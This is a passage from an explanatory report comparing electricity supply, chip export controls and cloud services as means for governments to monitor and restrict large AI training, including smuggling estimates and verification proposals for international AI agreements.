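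Ireland has a more centralized system, in which the national energy regulator sets conditions for new data centers. Data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024. In November 2021 the regulator told the grid companies to assess new data centers by whether their location was short of power, whether they could generate their own, and whether they could cut their use when asked. The grid operator then effectively stopped offering them new connections around Dublin until 2028. A policy the regulator adopted in December 2025 requires new data centers to provide generation or storage to match the power they request. They must also obtain at least 80% of their yearly electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland, with several years to reach that share.

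In Ireland, one regulator could set conditions on data center connections for the whole country without a dispute over state and federal authority. Some developers responded by seeking gas connections to generate their own electricity. The conditions concern security of supply and emissions, and don't single out AI.

### Could a condition cover what the computers do?

No current American condition on a grid connection concerns the purpose of the computing. FERC proposes to define a large load by megawatts and kilovolts. In its order, FERC asks for data on the "characteristics" of a load, but the examples concern the load's effects on the grid. Senate Bill 6 covers land, money and generators, and Abbott's order adds ownership, water and the local community.

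A government might want to know whether a foreign company owns a data center. But the owner often isn't the company that trains models there, and the owner's name doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

Governments have sometimes set special rules on electricity for one kind of computing, mostly cryptocurrency mining. In 2022 New York began a two-year halt in issuing air permits to fossil fuel power plants that supplied certain cryptocurrency mines on site. The law applied because of what the computers were calculating. In the same year the Canadian province of British Columbia suspended new connections for cryptocurrency miners and released its public utility from the obligation to serve them. A company challenged the decision in court and lost.

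British Columbia has since applied the idea to AI. In 2025 it announced that projects would compete for a limited supply of power, with 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centers every two years. It judges bids largely by their benefits to the province, but it could in principle also require safety testing or inspections.

An American state that wanted to do this would probably need a new law, and the law would have to do several things:

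1. Define the sites it covers, using computing capacity or purpose as well as megawatts, because a threshold in megawatts alone would also catch factories.
2. Release utilities from their duty to serve a site that doesn't meet the condition.
3. Choose an agency that can judge compliance, since a utility commission employs engineers and economists who have little reason to know about AI training.
4. Provide a penalty that works after the site opens, because its operator can change what the computers do the next day.

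The fourth requirement is the hardest to meet by controlling grid connections alone. Refusing a new connection deprives a company of a future site. Cutting off a running data center could interrupt services for hospitals, banks and other customers that use the same building, so a regulator might hesitate to do it. A fine or a limit on the site's power would be easier to use.

FERC would probably need an act of Congress to regulate AI training through conditions on power supplies. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether FERC's predecessor had to prohibit racial discrimination in employment by the companies it regulated. The Court held that the agency's duty to serve the "public interest" was a duty to promote plentiful supplies of energy at fair prices, not a general mandate to pursue public welfare. The agency could consider discrimination only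 where it affected those aims, for example by raising a company's costs. FERC would have difficulty regulating AI training on public interest grounds for the same reason.

A proposal that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 would halt construction of AI data centers until Congress passed national safeguards, including some on the safety of AI itself. It is the clearest American attempt to link data center construction to the behavior of AI systems, but it would restrict construction rather than the electricity supply, and it hasn't become law.

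### Is a slow connection real leverage?

The argument that delaying a power supply gives leverage depends on how fast AI computing grows. The record for AI computing at a single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a site planned to match the record when it opened would have about 30% of the record if it opened a year late, and about 9% if it opened two years late.

Waiting for power is also expensive. By Epoch AI's figures, the servers and networks for 1 GW of IT power cost $26 billion. A company that had already bought them and expected them to last five years would lose about $430 million in value for every month they sat idle. Most companies would try to time their purchases to avoid this, but the size of the loss gives an idea of what they might accept in return for a faster connection. Keeping logs of large training runs or admitting an inspector would cost far less.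 A government could therefore offer faster connections to companies that accept such conditions, which might meet less resistance than threatening to refuse a connection.

The main counterargument is that developers don't have to wait for a grid connection, because they can generate their own power or build elsewhere. Companies have planned more than 115 GW of on-site plants in the United States, although they may finish only a fraction of that. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with strict efficiency conditions. Much of the demand moved across the strait to Johor in Malaysia, which now has one of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database. In the United States, developers often request power in several places at once, so a costly condition in one state may only lead a developer to choose another of its sites.

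Developers can try to avoid a condition on a grid connection by generating their own power or moving elsewhere, but both are difficult. A site with its own gas turbines still needs equipment, fuel and usually an air permit, and most operators of such sites eventually want a grid connection. Moving requires land and another utility with spare capacity, and connections are slow because that capacity is scarce. A modest condition could therefore work even in a single state, as long as complying was less of a burden than leaving.

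A demanding condition, such as a limit on the size of training runs, would need to apply almost everywhere a developer could go, and to on-site power as well as the grid. No American utility regulator has jurisdiction that broad. Many officials also want data centers to get power quickly. When FERC announced its June orders, it called faster access to power critical to the innovation economy and national security, and its chairman spoke of giving investors certainty. An authority that competes for data centers, or that has orders to connect them quickly, has little reason to delay them to win concessions on AI.

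## How does energy compare with chips and cloud services as a point of leverage?

Governments already use two other points of control over AI computing, chip sales and the cloud companies that rent out chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026 it extended those restrictions to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

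| | Chips | Cloud services | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | How many chips of each type a buyer received | Who uses the computing, and how much | Where a site is, and the most power it can draw |
| How early | At the sale, usually a few months before the chips run | When a customer signs up | Often a year or more before the site opens |
| Who can see it | Chipmakers and their governments; analysts in part | The provider, and a government that makes it report | Anyone who can buy satellite pictures or read permits |
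| Must the operator cooperate? | Not for counting sales, but for checking where chips went | The provider must | Not for estimating size, but for reading a meter |
| How precisely it measures computing | Exact for the chipmaker, approximate for outsiders | Exact for the provider | Power within a factor of about 1.4; computing only if the chips are known |
| Who can stop it | The governments that control exports | The provider, or a government acting through it | Many utilities, regulators and local governments |

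Energy is most useful for detecting foreign data centers and least useful for restricting them. An analyst in Washington can estimate the power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from satellite images, but no American official can cut its electricity. By contrast, the US government can refuse a license for chips bound for Malaysia, but it often can't tell where chips are once they have shipped.

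A government controls electricity only on its own territory, but the United States can use chips to influence what companies build in other countries, as long as those companies want American technology.

### Counting chips at the factory

All advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, and Koopmanschap and Barten list the tightest bottlenecks. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that type of memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of factories needed for AI chips at fewer than 20.

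Analysts can follow chip output fairly closely without access to those factories. In early November 2026, Epoch AI reported that shipments by Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, had doubled in the third quarter to 2 million H100 equivalents. That is about as much computing power as two sites the size of Stargate Abilene.

Analysts can also identify the buyers of most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (78%) of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners. These figures are probably in H100 equivalents (H100e) rather than actual chips, because China's purchases of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip alone came to about 1.5 million.

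Epoch AI thinks the largest group of "other" owners is probably specialist AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which had 850 MW of active data center capacity. The rest include government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and national laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this computing too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

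Knowing who owns AI chips doesn't reveal where they are or who uses them. Epoch AI's ownership estimates start from the revenue that chip companies report, which they record when they deliver to their immediate customer. That customer may be a server assembler, and the chips may not run until months later. Epoch AI also counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing, own very little in these estimates. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of how much computing five leading developers use.

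Epoch AI's database of data centers covers about 46% of deployed AI computing. That share and the 78% come from different dates, but if they are comparable, Epoch AI knows the company but not the building for about a third of the world's AI computing.

### The limits of chip controls

Export controls are strongest before a sale, when a government can refuse a license. After that, the buyer can resell the chips or move them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100 equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's total and roughly a third of China's.

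Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways:

- **From the export side:** It added up alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. It then discounted them for false or exaggerated reports and scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody had detected. This gave a median of about 530,000.
- **From the Chinese market:** It multiplied the estimated number of illegal-chip vendors by the number of chips each one sold, and added an allowance for sales that bypassed them. This gave about 700,000.

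The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

Better tracking could extend control over chips past the sale, and Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to do it. Inspectors could count the chips in each data center and install cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, servers in known places could check a chip's rough location by timing its replies to their signals, since a distant chip would take longer to reply. Anyone who extracted the secret key inside the chip could fake the replies, so the chip would need stronger protection against tampering than current chips have.

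Chip controls also give the United States little influence over chips that China makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips, half of that in Huawei's Ascend 910C. American officials can slow this production by restricting the sale of manufacturing equipment, but they can't count the chips as they leave the factory. Satellite pictures of data centers are one way to check Chinese companies' own figures.

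### What cloud companies know

Cloud companies know which customers are using which chips and for how long, which can't be learned from chip sales or energy records. But they rarely volunteer this information. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would say.

This matters because renting may be China's largest source of AI computing. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million H100e in total, of which about 1.0 million is in data centers abroad. The estimates for each source vary widely in precision:

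- Legal imports: 395,000 to 570,000 H100e
- Domestic chips: 560,000 to 1.1 million
- Rented computing: 600,000 to 1.8 million
- Smuggled chips: about 194,000 to 1.3 million

ChinaTalk's high estimate is 1.4 times its low estimate for legal imports, three times for rented computing, and seven times for smuggled chips. ChinaTalk could use company reports for legal imports, but there is no comparable record of who rents computing in Southeast Asia.

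The largest uncertainty in the rental estimate comes from a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ChinaTalk associates with Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Satellite images could help estimate the power of such a site, but they wouldn't show what share of it ByteDance was using.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Before November 2026, US rules treated buying and renting chips differently. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, confirmed in May guidance that sales of restricted chips to Chinese companies need a license even when the companies are outside China. Renting the same chips in a foreign data center was generally legal.

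BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, largely closes that gap. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate who owns and controls their customers. The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online stores and social media companies.

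The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold for "significant" computing as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The threshold is surprisingly low:

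1. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.
2. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives about 760 H100s.
3. At about 1 kilowatt of facility power per H100e, they would need about 0.8 MW.

About 300 B200 GPUs would reach the threshold, and they fit in little more than four racks. Satellite detection is reliable only above about 10 MW, so regulators could not enforce this rule by searching satellite images or electricity records. Enforcement has to rely on what data center operators know about their customers.

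The threshold can also apply to several sites together if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. An outside observer can't see these connections. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

BIS enforces the rule through control over chips. A seller needs a license to export chips, or to transfer them later, if it knows they are going to a data center over the threshold. Data centers that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a company that needs new chips every year, but much weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants.

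The rule therefore gives the US government influence over a data center in Malaysia that it couldn't get through the local electricity supply. The threshold may change, because BIS published the rule as an interim one and is taking comments until January 19, 2027. It is also too early to know how well companies will comply.

A similar approach could work for American AI developers that rent their computing. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing, and all but Meta run cloud businesses. Their combined share was 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, and has grown since. A reporting rule for a few cloud providers would therefore cover most of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use. It would miss much of the work at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which train models on their own chips. An energy record covers all these companies' large sites, whether they own or rent them.

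### What control over electricity can do

One advantage of electricity over chips as a means of control is that a data center needs it continuously. A government has only one chance to block the sale of an AI chip, while it could cut the power at any time, which would stop chips of any origin, including smuggled ones. But the authority to do this is split among many bodies, most of which may act only for reasons of cost, reliability, land use or pollution. The authority is also entirely domestic, so China could cut the power to a Chinese data center, but the countries most worried about that data center could not.

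This makes electricity more useful for enforcing an agreement that a government has already accepted than for putting pressure on another country. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) uses it for enforcement. Most AI chips would move into monitored facilities, and if inspectors couldn't be sure what some of them were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off while inspectors kept checking that they stayed off. This wouldn't require the grid operator, because the inspectors would already be at the site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown the most reliable last resort, because a facility's power can be cut from a single point.

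### How verification proposals use energy

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or for checking compliance with them. All eight would track chips, either during production or by registering their locations. Five would monitor power consumption to look for hidden sites, and six would use satellites.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives energy one of the larger roles. It describes ten verification methods, five of which a country could use without the consent of the country it suspects: energy monitoring, satellite and aerial pictures, whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence. A government could obtain another country's grid data through espionage, or measure activity on the grid with its own devices. It would then estimate from the energy use how many operations a data center had performed.

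Economists have used a similar approach, comparing China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and suggesting that the official growth figures were too high. A rough conversion can reveal that kind of exaggeration, but checking compliance with a training limit requires more precision. Wasil and colleagues expect coarse measurements to detect only large violations, and later tests by Kimpson and colleagues support this caution.

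A country could also evade monitoring by disguising a data center's energy use or by putting the data center inside a power plant. The power plant might also hide it from satellites, because many power plants already have cooling towers and substations. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend combining monitoring methods, so that one can detect what another misses.

Baker and colleagues propose power meters to check declared work inside known data centers. They list satellite images only as a supplement, among methods they consider less robust. To find hidden sites, they rely more on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

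According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative combines power monitoring to find hidden sites with power and network measurements inside known ones. It also includes chip tracking and factory inspections, so energy is one check among several.

An operator could slow down a training run to make it resemble inference. If that halved the chips' activity, training would take twice as long, which a determined government might accept. Scher and Thiergart propose a way to make readings taken inside a site harder to manipulate. Inspectors would get temporary access to the operator's code, so they would know which job was running while they recorded power use and similar measurements. They could then check later readings against those of the approved jobs, without seeing the code again.

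### Why Scher and Thiergart track chips

Scher and Thiergart disagree with Wasil and colleagues about how useful energy monitoring is for finding secret data centers. They would rely mainly on tracking chips, for three reasons.

Small sites are easy to hide because a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, and hundreds of existing data centers already have that much power. A country could link 20 of these clusters to train a model that would otherwise need 100,000 chips at one site. Even if this cost 30% more, a government that wanted to break an agreement could afford it. Governments can also generate a lot of electricity away from the public grid. The US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors.

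**Chips are closer than power to what an agreement regulates.** In 2024, data centers used more than 80% of their power for work other than AI. That share has probably fallen, because so many of the largest new sites are for AI, but ordinary data centers are still numerous. A rule covering every data center above 5 MW would therefore bring inspectors to many sites with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks.

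**The supply chain is narrow.** Inspectors could monitor fewer than 20 factories more easily than thousands of data centers.

The argument about small sites is stronger when an agreement sets a lower limit. A run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days needs about 167,000 H100e. Split into clusters of 5,000, with 30% extra computing to make up for the slower links, it would need about 44 sites. Nobody has publicly shown a run of that size across so many places, and every additional site brings more people who might report it. But a run of 10²⁵ operations fits in one building that satellites would probably miss, so for a low limit, Scher and Thiergart's conclusion holds even if linking distant sites never works well.

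Chip tracking, the method Scher and Thiergart prefer, has a weakness too. The 44 sites would need about 217,000 H100e, and Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved three times that into China by the end of 2025. Tracking under today's export controls therefore isn't tight enough to rule out a secret run of this size. It could become much tighter if the countries with chip factories cooperated, so Scher and Thiergart want governments to start tracking existing chips early.

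They don't reject energy entirely. They conclude that an international agreement should monitor both chips and data center construction, with more weight on chips. For domestic regulation, they think focusing on data centers may be enough, because companies are less able than governments to hide them.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain that if every new chip goes into a monitored facility, inspectors need to search for hidden data centers only once, when the agreement starts. Energy evidence would matter most during that search, when nobody yet has a complete record of where the existing chips are.

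Energy evidence can also narrow the possibilities that chip records leave open. If a million H100e were unaccounted for, chip records alone could not rule out that they were all at one site, where they could train a very large model. But such a site would need about 1 GW, which would be extremely hard to hide from satellites. To stay below the 10 MW at which detection becomes reliable, a country would have to divide the chips among at least 100 sites.

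### When the sources disagree

Comparing chip sales with known data centers can reveal missing chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

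An estimate of the sites' power could provide a separate check. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the missing chips were B200s. If the same was true of all the imports and the rest were H100s, the calculation would be:

1. An average chip needs about 1.9 kilowatts of IT power, including its share of the other equipment.
2. All 136,000 chips would need about 260 MW.
3. The 86,000 that Nvidia found would need about 165 MW.

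Epoch AI's estimates from cooling equipment are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true power, so an estimate for sites with 165 MW would usually fall between about 118 and 231 MW. An estimate in that range would suggest that the sites were too small for all the imported chips. It wouldn't be proof, because about one estimate in five is off by more than that factor, and it couldn't show where the missing chips had gone.

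Prosecutors made a similar argument in a larger case, in which the US Justice Department charged several employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through another company. According to the indictment, that company didn't have the capacity to store or use so many servers, and most of them went on to China. A buyer's lack of space and power can therefore be a warning sign before anyone finds the chips. An exporter could check by asking for the buyer's electricity contract and comparing it with the order.

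Trade records can also conflict. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A sixfold difference is hard to explain by the innocent reasons such records often differ, such as how countries treat goods passing through. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also found chips reaching China through Southeast Asia and through purchases by universities.

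A mismatch between chips and known data centers is much less informative for the whole world than for one company. Most of the computing missing from Epoch AI's database is probably in ordinary data centers, and some chips are in warehouses or in transit. A mismatch is suspicious only where researchers have nearly complete lists of both the chips and the sites. They may have these for a single importer, but not for a country like China.

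Agreement between the sources can also mislead, because estimates of a site's computing power often depend on records of the owner's chip purchases, which leave out smuggled chips. Suppose satellite pictures showed a new Chinese site with 200 MW of IT power. It would have about 95,000 H100 equivalents if it used the same mix of Huawei chips as Horinger, but about 247,000 if it used smuggled B300s and matched the efficiency of Stargate Abilene. The buildings and cooling equipment might look much the same either way, so an analyst who assumed Huawei chips could miss more than half of the site's computing power.
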